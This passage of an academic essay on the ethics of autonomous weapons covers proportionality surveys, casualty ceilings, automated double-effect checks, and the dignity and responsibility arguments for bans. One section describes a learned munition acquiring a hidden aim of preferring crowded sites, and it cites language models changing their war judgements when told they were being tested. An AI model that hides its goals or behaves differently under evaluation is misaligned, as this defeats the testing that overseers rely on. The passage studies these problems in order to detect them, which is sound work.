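All participants read about a war in which state B had invaded state A without justification to annex territory. In one scenario, A's army could attack the headquarters of B's general staff, which had considerable strategic value. In the other, it could attack a fairly small air base, one of B's three. Both targets were next to densely populated areas, and the opportunity to attack would probably be gone the next day. Because many people confuse proportionality with necessity, the researchers stipulated that A could not gain the same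 advantage through a less harmful attack.

Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, permissible almost regardless of how many it killed, or permissible up to a maximum they named. They could also decline to answer. The researchers first told some participants that the attack would kill about 30 civilians, to test whether this figure would influence the maximum they named. They also varied the order of the scenarios and whether the attack was in the past or the future.

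The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, as one would expect of people who understood the principle. But the maximum numbers they named were very different:

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
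| US public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

In the middle half of the academics' answers for the headquarters, the largest number is ten times the smallest. A few very large answers raised the mean to 2,027 deaths for the academics and 11,448 for the officers. These figures include only people who named a number. For the headquarters, 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers did so.

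Statman and colleagues proposed a fairly lenient test of agreement: the middle half of the experts' answers should span a range no wider than the median. They split the academics and the officers into Americans and non-Americans, and none of the four groups passed in either case. The non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of range to median of 1.15 for the headquarters, while the American officers' ratio was 5.43. American experts generally named higher numbers and disagreed more. It made no real difference whether academics were lawyers or philosophers, or whether officers had seen combat.

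The experts did better on sensitivity. On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, but the public did not reliably do so. The results on irrelevant influences were less clear. At least one of the three affected the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect on the officers.

### What the disagreement means for a machine

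The disagreement in the experiment does not show that all answers are equally good, since experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Agreement would not have proved them right either. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replied to Statman and colleagues, attributes the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of the military advantage. Better information would reduce only the differences in estimates. The scenarios left the advantage vague, so a real military staff with detailed intelligence might disagree less.

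But the experiment suggests that a machine could not meet the standard just by copying the experts. For the headquarters, a programmer would allow 125 deaths using the academics' median or 50 using the officers', and the data give no reason to prefer either group. A machine trained on all the answers could be consistent and still have no authority for its number, because its consistency would come from how the programmer chose to combine conflicting answers.

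It is also hard to take a cautious figure from the data. Three quarters of the officers who named a number for the headquarters accepted about 30 deaths or more. The share among all the officers is lower, because this calculation leaves out those who thought no civilian death acceptable. None of these numbers applies to a single radar, which is worth much less than an army's headquarters.

The officers' answers varied so widely that anyone who objects that a machine cannot judge proportionality reliably also has to explain why they trust officers to do so. Officers can at least explain their decisions and hear objections, but the people objecting will have no agreed number for acceptable civilian harm either.

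### Whether lives and military advantage share a scale

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* quotes Sulitzeanu-Kenan on the coefficient that would turn military value into a permitted number of deaths: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". This could mean that a correct number exists but nobody knows it, or that there isn't one because lives and military advantage are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures both.

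A thought experiment supports the second view. Suppose the commander cannot decide between A and C, and an engineer then raises C's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.61. If the two options had been exactly equal in value, C should now be better. Yet the commander may be just as undecided as before, which suggests that they were never equal. Someone who believes in a hidden exchange rate can reply that she is unsure what the rate is, and that a small improvement does not remove her uncertainty. Either way, she has no precise figure for *V* to give the munition.

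Kremnitzer suggests expressing the military advantage in lives saved wherever possible. If destroying the radar would save five airmen, and their lives count equally with the patients', then *V* is 5*h* and B is the best option. This puts harm and advantage in the same unit, but a soldier's life may not count equally with a civilian's, and the number of lives saved is often guesswork. He also suggests that commanders ask what loss among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. A commander who would call it a crime to kill two of her own country's patients for one radar should not choose A.

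Lawyers usually apply the *reasonable commander* standard, under which harm is not excessive if a sensible officer with the information available at the time could have judged it so. Investigators must ignore what came to light later, but Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, treat it as an open question whether legal experts and people with field experience can do this. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, accepts that reasonable commanders will often weigh the competing considerations differently, and argues that the law favours this flexibility over a fixed line.

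The standard suits a court, which only has to judge whether a decision was so bad that no reasonable commander could have made it. It is much less useful to a programmer, who has to choose the number of civilian deaths to accept before the attack. If reasonable commanders would accept anything between 30 and 200 deaths, the standard rules out 5,000 but gives no reason to choose 50 over 150.

### Choosing without an exact rate

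A range of exchange rates can be enough to identify the best option. If reasonable people disagree about the radar's value but all put it between 4*h* and 7*h*, B has the highest expected value on every view, since it is better than C whenever *V* is above 3*h* and better than A whenever *V* is below 8.5*h*. Philosophers call such a ranking a *partial ordering*, because it ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. If the range extends from 4*h* to 10*h*, A and B are unranked, and the commander needs another rule, such as choosing the option with fewer deaths. That rule would exclude A but would not forbid C, because an attacker who accepts a lower chance of success to spare civilians wrongs nobody in the clinic.

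Precedents can also provide a partial ordering. If a court has condemned a strike that was expected to kill five civilians for one radar, a strike expected to kill six for an identical radar is worse, and software could make that comparison without a value for *V*. But there are very few precedents. Amichai Cohen, another of the legal scholars who replied to Statman and colleagues, notes that international criminal courts have convicted people of disproportionate attacks only where they also failed to take precautions, and never because of the number of deaths alone. As a substitute for precedents, Kremnitzer proposes that experienced commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges hold mock trials of varied cases.

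The easiest method to code is a fixed ceiling on expected civilian deaths. The US military has used one called the *non-combatant casualty value*. If the estimate for a strike exceeds this value, the commander must refer the decision to a higher authority. (Drinkall adapted the idea in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* to measure how much civilian harm language models tolerate.) An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its operators can't refer the decision to anyone, so its ceiling has to be an absolute limit.

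With a ceiling of one expected death, the munition could carry out B or C but not A. The ceiling does not depend on the target's value. If the radar is nearly obsolete and *V* is only 0.2*h*, B stays under the ceiling but is disproportionate, because it achieves 0.14*h* of good for 0.3*h* of harm. The ceiling also permits B when another option would work equally well and kill nobody, so a test of necessity is still needed.

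An expected toll of 0.3 deaths can mean a 30 per cent chance of one death or a 1 per cent chance of 30. The figure excludes the injured, and perhaps those who die later because the clinic has closed. It also doesn't reflect who the victims are. *Collateral Kids* (2024) argues that morality and the law both require attackers to give more weight to the deaths of children than to those of adults. Because the ceiling applies to each strike separately, a hundred strikes with 0.3 expected deaths each would be expected to kill 30 people without any strike exceeding it.

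The choice of a ceiling on civilian harm is also partly political. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) describes six studies in which Julia Elad-Strenger, Statman and Thomas Kessler asked thousands of Israelis and Americans about wars of self-defence. People on the right consistently accepted more unintended civilian deaths than people on the left, even when the countries were fictional. The main explanation was how strongly people cared about harm and fairness to individuals. Showing participants what their own political side supposedly thought did not change their judgements. An engineer who sets the ceiling alone may therefore build their own politics into the weapon, which is a good reason for accountable officials to set it openly.

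Statman and colleagues would keep the principle of proportionality, since experts can still recognise plainly excessive harm. For doubtful cases, they suggest that states might refrain from attacking unless their existence is threatened, though they acknowledge that restraint can leave a state's own civilians exposed. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, questions whether the principle can give practical guidance and proposes understanding it through virtue ethics.

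Cohen would rely less on the number and more on what attackers do before and after a strike. He wants them to gather the intelligence a reasonable commander would, plan to reduce the harm, warn civilians unless this would defeat the operation, leave the decision to whoever knows most about how the strike would affect civilians, and investigate whenever civilians are hurt. The radar munition could help by recording what signals it received and when it dived, but people would have to do nearly everything else, most of it before launch.

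## Intention, reasons and the doctrine of double effect

Two attacks can kill the same number of civilians and do the same amount of good, yet many people think one is worse. In the standard example, a *tactical bomber* destroys a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill ten civilians who live next door. A *terror bomber* kills ten civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. If both attacks shorten the war by a week, a test that only weighs deaths against benefits gives the same result for both.

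The *doctrine of double effect* can. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, and in its usual form it permits an act with a good and a bad effect if:

- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
- the bad effect is not a means to the good one;
- the good effect is large enough to justify the bad one, which is a requirement of proportionality.

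The tactical bomber can meet all four conditions, but the terror bomber cannot, because civilian deaths are her means of frightening the enemy. Additional Protocol I draws a similar distinction by forbidding attacks on civilians as such and, separately, violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them.

The two bombers would also act differently if the ten civilians moved to a school across town. The tactical bomber would still attack the factory and be glad they had gone, while the terror bomber would have to attack the school.

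### Whose intention counts

A munition has no wish to frighten anyone, so anybody who applies the doctrine to an autonomous weapon has to decide whose intention matters.

One answer is that only the commander's intention matters. If she sends the munition to destroy the radar and merely foresees that patients may die, she is like the tactical bomber. If she sends it to an area full of clinics in the hope that it will hit some, she is a terror bomber, even though the software is the same. This seems right for a simple munition, which has no plan except the one she gave it. It works less well for a system that makes its own plans. Suppose she orders such a system to silence the radar, and its software calculates that bombing the clinic would make the crew leave their post to help. She never intended this, so the doctrine, applied only to her intention, does not condemn the attack, although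 the plan works by harming patients.

A second answer is to define the machine's intention functionally, by the structure of its plan, in which some effects are goals, some are steps towards the goals and the rest are by-products. An engineer can often read this structure from a planning program and block any plan that includes civilian harm as a step, without having to settle whether the program really intends anything.

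Other philosophers think intention has no bearing on whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it absurd to tell him that it depends on his intentions. T. M. Scanlon argued that intentions mainly matter when we judge how someone made a decision. In his view, terror bombing is wrong because soldiers may endanger civilians only for a military advantage such as destroying weapons, and frightening the population is not an advantage of that kind.

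This view would make a programmer's task simpler, but even someone who accepts it has good reason to inspect a machine's plans, because, as Scanlon grants, intentions help to predict behaviour. A system whose plan requires civilian casualties will search for civilians, unlike one that causes them as a by-product. If a strike wrecks both a factory and the houses beside it, investigators need to know which the system was aiming at before they let it fly again.

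### A program for double effect

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns the doctrine into conditions that a computer can check. It uses a logic called the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, whose core records which events start or end which states of affairs, and when. The logic also has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do, so a formula can state that the munition intends at 10:00 that the radar be destroyed by 10:05.

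The special operators are needed because ordinary logic allows one name for a thing to be replaced with another, which can misstate what a person intends. If a commander intends to destroy the vehicle at a certain grid reference, and that vehicle is an ambulance, it does not follow that she intends to destroy an ambulance.

The table applies the conditions to the full-charge strike on the radar near the clinic. As before, *V* is the value of destroying the radar and *h* is the badness of one civilian death. The program cannot handle uncertainty, so the table assumes the strike will certainly destroy the radar and kill two patients.

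| Condition | What the program checks | The clinic strike |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden | No prohibition follows from what the program knows | Passes, unless someone has entered a ban on strikes near clinics |
| The good outweighs the bad by enough | The net benefit up to a chosen time exceeds a threshold, γ | Passes if *V* − 2*h* is greater than γ |
| The agent intends a good effect | It intends at least one, and the net benefit still exceeds γ without the other good effects | Passes if destroying the radar is the goal and is valuable enough by itself |
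| The agent intends no bad effect | No such intention follows from what the program knows | Passes, unless harming patients is a goal |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | The good effect would still follow without the people or things involved in the bad one | Passes, as the next part explains |
| The agent would rather not have to act | Nothing; the researchers left this for later work | Not checked |

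If the chosen time is one hour after the strike, the program does not count patients who die the following week because the clinic has closed. It treats the conditions on prohibitions and on intending harm as met unless it can prove otherwise. If it has not been given the fact that the clinic is protected, it derives no prohibition and the strike passes. The condition on means is stricter, because the program has to prove that the harm is not a means.

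Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, a switch can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a person in front of it. Each death counted as −1 and γ was 0.5, so killing one person to save two was beneficial enough. The program accepted using the switch but rejected pushing the person. Each version needed fewer than 40 formulae, and every step took about a second or less.

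This shows the program applying only one condition of the doctrine, that the harm must not be a means to the good effect. The researchers told the program that it ought to save the two people, and the program derived its intention from that obligation. It therefore had no intention to kill the third person even in the pushing case, which failed only because his death was a means of saving the other two. Nor does the demonstration show that the program could work on a battlefield, where nobody can write down all the relevant facts in 40 formulae.

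The program can also check other systems if it has access to their intentions and prohibitions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say it cannot check a complete black box. An engineer could have the system report its own intentions, but the check would then depend on the report being accurate.

### The clinic without its patients

To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. For example, suppose someone breaks a window with a stone. If the statements about the stone are deleted, it no longer follows that the window breaks, so the stone's flight was a means of breaking it.

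In the clinic case, the program removes the patients from the scenario. The radar still transmits, and the munition still finds and destroys it, so the patients' deaths are a side effect.

Suppose a planning system proposes to hit the clinic so that the radar crew will run over to help and the radar will stop operating. If the clinic had no patients, the crew would have nobody to rescue and would stay at their post, so the plan would fail. The harm to the patients is therefore a means, and the program blocks this plan even though both plans might kill the same number of patients and protect the same aircraft.

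Some plans fall between these two. Suppose the system has two munitions, and the first can explode at either end of the compound. At the far end it harms nobody, and the second munition has a 0.7 chance of destroying the radar truck, which may drive away. At the near end the first munition injures patients, and the ambulances that come for them block the road, which raises the chance to 0.9. The plan would probably succeed without the injuries, but they are the only reason to prefer the near end. A test that only checks whether the plan would still succeed without them may miss this.

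### Intention in causal models

Definitions of intention that compare a plan with its alternatives handle such cases better. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner use *causal models*, which represent the world as variables that influence one another. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if that influence is part of the reason for its choice. This is the case if some other action would be at least as good as the chosen one when the variable takes the same value whatever the agent does.

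Suppose a munition's software scores 10 points for destroying a radar, subtracts 1 for using up the munition and ignores harm to patients. If diving has a 0.9 chance of destroying the radar, it scores 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, while holding fire scores 0. If the radar had the same 0.9 chance of being destroyed without the dive, holding fire would score 9 and there would be no reason to dive. The munition therefore intends to affect the radar. It does not intend to harm the patients, because if they would suffer the same harm without the dive, diving would still score 8 and holding fire 0.

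The result is different for the plan with two munitions. The costs are equal, so only the chances matter, and the near end scores 9 against 7 for the far end. If the patients would be injured and the ambulances would block the road whichever end the system chose, the far end would also score 9. The near end would then lose its advantage, so the system intends the injuries.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues set out to correct a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's further definition, which covers intending to bring about a particular outcome. That definition is based on the best possible outcome. In Ward and colleagues' example, an algorithm recommends content to a user, and its best possible outcome is that the user falls asleep, which it cannot influence. The earlier definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when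 the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues look instead for the specific outcomes that give the agent reason to choose its policy.

They also applied their definition to learned systems, inferring the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from their behaviour. This is useful because a learned weapon may have aims that nobody wrote down. Suppose engineers train a munition on strikes that analysts marked as successful, mostly those after which a camera showed bodies. The munition may learn to prefer crowded sites. Testers could check for this by running a simulation in which the radar is destroyed whatever the munition does, and seeing whether the munition still dives when people are nearby. The results would be reliable only if the system behaved the same way outside the test, and Chupilkin found that one sentence about being tested changed language models' judgements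 about war.

### Where the tests go wrong

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs her victims only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. Her plan would still work if they turned out to be alive afterwards. If intention covers only what a plan strictly requires, she does not intend their deaths, and the doctrine no longer prohibits her bombing. Philosophers call this the problem of *closeness*, because the harm is so closely tied to the means that separating them seems artificial.

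In a causal model, whether a bomber intends to kill can depend on how an engineer draws the diagram. Suppose the bomber wants to frighten the enemy by making people seem dead. If the diagram shows the blast causing deaths, and the deaths causing people to seem dead, then making the deaths certain would frighten the enemy even without the bomb, so the deaths count as intended. If it shows death and seeming dead as separate effects of the blast, making the deaths certain without the bomb would frighten nobody, so the deaths do not count as intended.

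Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid this problem because their test deletes the victims entirely, so the victims cannot even seem dead. But the test rules out too much. If it deletes the radar's operators, nobody switches the radar on and the munition never finds it. The test therefore classifies the operators' deaths as a means, although the commander would be just as pleased if they all left a second before impact. The result also depends on how the program's knowledge is worded. If the program records the radar's position as "40 metres north of the clinic" rather than as map coordinates, deleting the clinic also deletes the radar's position, and damage to the clinic looks like a means of destroying the radar.

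Warren Quinn proposed a way round the closeness problem, which was to consider whether a plan needs to *involve* its victims in something that will foreseeably harm them. A programmer could adapt this by leaving everyone in place and supposing that the attack does not affect them:

| Plan | Does it still work if the people are unaffected? | Is the harm a means? |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb civilians so that the enemy surrenders | No, nobody seems dead | Yes |
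| Destroy the radar beside the clinic | Yes | No |
| Destroy a crewed radar | Yes | No |
| Hit the clinic to draw the crew away | No, nobody needs rescuing | Yes |

This version fits most people's judgements about all four plans, but has trouble with a kind of case that Frances Kamm discusses. Suppose the enemy would replace the radar within an hour unless its trucks were busy evacuating patients injured in the strike. The commander destroys the radar only because she expects the trucks to be busy. If the patients were unharmed, the strike would achieve nothing, so the test counts their injuries as a means. Kamm distinguishes acting *because* a harm will occur from acting *in order that* it occur, and thinks the first may be permissible. The commander acts in the first way, since she aims to disable the radar and relies on a side effect to keep it out of action.

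For a programmed limit, this error is easier to accept than the acquittal of a terror bomber, because it would forbid a strike that may be permissible rather than allow a wrongful one.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument against autonomous weapons, besides the one about codifying moral judgement. It concerns motives:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
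2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because that requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to regard something as a reason.
3. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it chooses exactly the targets that a good soldier would.

The first premise extends *right intention*, a traditional condition for going to war, to the conduct of each soldier. The idea is old, and Skerker and colleagues, who include Purves and Jenkins, mention that Augustine and later Christian writers attended to the state of a soldier's will.

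The main example for the argument is a sociopathic soldier, in a passage that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier fights for a just cause and obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he never regards the harm an action does to someone as a reason against it. Purves and his co-authors think that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about sending a machine. They admit that some sociopaths will always get into an army unnoticed, but say that a policy of deploying them in large numbers would be different.

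Large benefits could outweigh the objection, but it still has an odd consequence, which Purves and his co-authors accept. A landmine that could distinguish soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the improved mine selects whom to kill. They would weigh this objection against the civilian lives the improved mine spared. But it is hard to see how a mine's inability to select its targets benefits anyone in the minefield.

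The first premise also seems too demanding for human beings. Suppose a gunner who hates everyone of the enemy's nationality shoots down a bomber on its way to bomb a town. His motive is vile, but nobody in the town would want him to hold fire. Purves and colleagues defend the importance of motives with an everyday case, in which giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous but giving them to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The case shows that a motive can change the value of an act, but the spiteful person is still allowed to give Mary flowers. A defender of double effect can likewise say that the gunner is allowed to fire, since his plan does not use harm to an innocent person as a means.

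Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. They say that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are preferable to ordinary troops who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right one. On this view, a concern about reasons favours soldiers only if we assume that they always act for the right ones.

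That conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose soldiers fire 100 otherwise justified shots, 85 for the right reasons and 15 out of hatred, and a machine fires 100 for no reason. If a hateful shot counts as 1 unit of wrong and a shot without reasons as *x* units, the machine does better only if *x* is below 0.15. Most people would probably rather face a sociopath than a sadist, but that preference does not show that killing for no reason is less than 0.15 times as wrong as killing out of hatred.

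Dombrovszki objects that the argument would also count against driverless cars, which may sometimes have to choose whom to hit. Purves and his co-authors answer that cars have a peaceful purpose and would rarely make lethal decisions, whereas weapons would make them constantly. Dombrovszki thinks only accidental killings of noncombatants should count in this comparison, because combatants are legitimate targets. This reply assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether a machine may kill even a legitimate target. Purves and his co-authors are also willing to hold cars to a high standard.

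Dombrovszki's better reply is that the right reasons may belong to the people who give the orders. Commanders carry much of the responsibility for what soldiers do, so it may be enough if commanders act with the right intention. He adds that armies want machines without a moral sense because such machines follow directions precisely. *A case for “killer robots”* reports a similar reply by the philosopher Susanne Burri. She thinks it is enough that a conscientious commander deploys the weapon only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make lethal harm permissible, so the machine does not need to replace a soldier in every situation.

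This answers the objection for the radar munition, as long as the commander's reasons apply to its targets. She has a good reason to attack whoever is operating a radar that guides missiles towards her aircraft, and like an artillery officer, she does not need to know their names. But if the crew surrender and leave the radar running, her reason no longer applies to them, and the munition will still dive. A soldier on the spot might notice the surrender and stop, but the commander can respond only if she finds out in time and can still call the munition off.

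## Dignity and responsibility as grounds for an absolute ban

Better technology could deal with the crew who surrender but leave their radar running. Engineers could add a camera that recognises raised hands, or a link that lets the commander call off the dive. Other objections would remain however much the technology improved. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) separates the two kinds of objection. Christof Heyns, a lawyer who had served as the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, drew the same distinction in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) by asking whether machines can do the job and whether they should. He answered no to the second question. He thought nobody should use fully autonomous weapons against human beings, even if the weapons came to aim better than people and could save many lives.

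Only an objection that would still hold if the technology improved can support an absolute ban, since a ban based on poor sensors should end when the sensors improve. The two main candidates concern the dignity of the people attacked and responsibility for their deaths.

### The dignity argument

Heyns, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow give different versions of an argument with roughly this structure:

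1. Anyone who deliberately kills a person owes that person a certain kind of regard, even when the killing is otherwise permissible.
2. Only a human being can give this regard, by making a decision about the killing.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks a person, no human being has made that decision.
4. So the attack wrongs the person, however accurate the weapon is.

Heyns argues that attackers owe their targets deliberation, including some thought about whether there is an alternative to attacking. Without it, in words that the ICRC quotes, the targets "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points. Heyns does not object to autonomous functions in weapons over which people keep meaningful control.

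Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, starts from the rights to life and to due process, which others may override only under limited conditions. He argues that a human with a duty to make a considered and informed decision must determine whether those conditions hold "in each and every case", so nobody may delegate the authority to start lethal force to an automated process. The argument is appealing in a courtroom, where a defendant tried by a program could complain that nobody had heard his case, even if the program reached correct verdicts more often than judges do. It is weaker in war than in policing, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing anyway, and an artillery officer may shell a sleeping platoon without considering any of its members. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Heyns called force from unmanned systems in policing an "affront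 to human dignity".

Sparrow builds on Nagel's idea that hostility is a relation between persons. In *Robots and respect*, he argues that an attacker must acknowledge what about the target makes him liable to attack. When a machine selects the target, nobody decides whether this particular man should live or die, so the relation is missing.

### One death, four weapons

Suppose an enemy soldier, a legitimate target, is walking to his radar at dawn when an attack kills him instantly, without warning, and harms nobody else. A soldier might have watched him through a rifle sight and fired. An officer might have launched a cruise missile at the path because enemy troops use it every morning. The man might have stepped on a mine that an engineer laid last week. Or an autonomous gun might have matched his outline and rifle to its target profile and fired.

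| Weapon | Did a person choose this man? | Could a person have spared him at the last moment? | What about him affected the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes | Yes | Whatever the soldier noticed |
| Cruise missile | No, only a place and a time | Only if the officer could divert it | Nothing |
| Landmine | No, only a place | No | His weight |
| Autonomous gun | No, only a profile, a place and a period | Only with an abort link | His outline and his rifle |

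If the second premise requires a decision about each individual, it rules out the gun, the missile and most artillery. If it requires only that somebody judged everyone likely to be on the path at dawn to be a legitimate target, the missile meets it. But the gun might meet it too, if an officer switched it on for ten minutes to cover the same path. The gun does no worse than the mine in any of the columns.

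Sparrow accepts that if a missile officer can respect strangers 1,000 km away, it is unclear why respect should be impossible when an autonomous weapon is used. He adds that the comparison may make people more uneasy about missiles and mines. However, most objections to mines concern the civilians they maim, so the treaty against them does not show that mines violate soldiers' dignity.

A defender of the argument could say that only the gun takes over a choice between people. But this has the odd consequence, discussed in the previous section, that a more discriminating mine is open to an extra objection.

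Unlike the other three attackers, the rifleman might have decided not to shoot. The ICRC stresses that a person may decline to attack a lawful target for wider ethical reasons, while an autonomous weapon attacks whenever the signature matches. Suppose riflemen spare 5 of every 100 men they could lawfully shoot. A programmer could match that figure by making the gun hold fire at random 5 per cent of the time, but hardly anyone would think this made the gun more respectful. People seem to value the rifleman's response to the man himself, who may be limping or look about sixteen, and the missile officer cannot respond to him in that way either.

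Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among the critics of the use of dignity in this debate. One problem is that the word has several meanings. If dignity means freedom from humiliation, a man who dies instantly and unaware loses none of it, whichever weapon kills him. If it means a status that forbids treating him as a mere thing, the missile seems at least as bad as the gun, because it would have hit the path whether or not he was there.

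Banning autonomous weapons to protect dignity can also increase civilian deaths. Suppose an army would kill 100 civilians in a campaign using human gunners and 60 using autonomous guns. Under a ban, 40 more civilians die to protect the dignity of enemy soldiers, most of whom die either way. Defenders of the ban cannot appeal to the difference between killing and letting die, because the same army kills the extra 40. People who believe in side constraints could better reply that an army should not attack if its only two ways of attacking are both wrong.

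Some defenders of robotic weapons argue that civilians may prefer them to soldiers because they are more precise. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the attacker in effect threatens to send soldiers if the civilians refuse. He is right that their preference does not give the army permission to attack. But if an attack will happen anyway, it would be strange to choose the more dangerous method out of respect for the people it endangers.

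### Respect as a convention

If an autonomous weapon is only a tool, the officer who uses it does the killing, and Sparrow argues that her choice of tool can express contempt for the target. He compares this to mutilating a corpse, which causes no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and he thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. On this view, using an autonomous aircraft can express contempt even if a helicopter or a remotely piloted drone could fire the same missile, because the officer's weapon is the whole system, including the aircraft.

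There is some evidence for such a convention. The ICRC cites a 2017 poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, in which 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them. Opposition ranged from 31 per cent in India to 69 per cent in Russia. In a 2015 survey of 1,000 people, 60 per cent said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than by an autonomous one. These answers may reflect a fear of malfunctions. But a 2017 study of Dutch defence staff and the American public compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences, and a lack of respect for human dignity was still one of the main objections.

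Simpson and Müller expect the public's aversion to robotic killing to fade. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout machines until they got used to them, and few people now consider artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Sparrow accepts that his argument would no longer hold if the public came to regard robotic killing as normal, although he suspects that outrage will grow instead. His argument gives states a reason to agree on a ban while the aversion lasts. It is a weak basis for calling the weapons evil in themselves, because it implies that using them would stop being wrong once the practice was common enough to seem normal.

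### Sparrow's trilemma

An earlier argument, in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), concerns responsibility for a wrongful killing. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and bombs them in full knowledge of the situation, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who could fairly be charged when there is no pilot.

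- **The programmer** is to blame if the design was careless. But if the makers warned that the machine might choose wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. A machine that learns can also make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commander** resembles an artillery officer, who answers for shells that land off target because she accepted that risk when she fired. Sparrow thinks this works if "autonomous" means only "unpredictable". If the machine really chooses its targets, it is unfair to blame her for a choice she did not control.
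- **The machine** is no better a candidate, because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that matters morally. If a robot could suffer like that, it would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

Sparrow adds the premise that, in a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths of enemies and civilians. He calls this a minimal form of respect for the enemy and says that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. In his view, using a weapon is unethical if typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, but occasional accidents for which nobody is to blame do not rule it out.

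Machines of this kind would be like child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to deserve blame. This responsibility gap depends on a rich notion of autonomy. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The radar munition only compares signals with a stored pattern, so if it destroys the weather radar, the people who chose the pattern and the search area can answer for it. The trilemma therefore gives no reason to ban every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

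Sparrow also says that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. But a mine is not autonomous in his rich sense, and an army can know who laid it. "Responsibility" here therefore seems to mean deciding who will die, which is the concern of the dignity argument, rather than answering for a death afterwards.

### Tolerable failure rates

Simpson and Müller deny that nearly autonomous weapons would create Sparrow's responsibility gap. They point out that nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, is responsible for the killings by children it abducted, along with the adults who helped him. It is negligent to give a task to someone who lacks the competence for it, such as letting a learner driver take a car out alone, even if she is almost competent. A commander who sends out a machine that might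 decide to bomb prisoners is negligent in the same way.

The case is harder when everyone has taken proper care and the weapon still kills a civilian. To address it, Simpson and Müller introduce the *tolerance level*, which is how reliable a system has to be, given its value, its cost, the harm it may do and who bears the risk. Their first example is a bridge. If it collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a sound bridge falls in a flood of a size expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

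In their second example, a standard allows a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug has failed this standard. The company is still responsible for the harm and may owe the patient compensation, but it is not *blameworthy* if the drug meets the standard.

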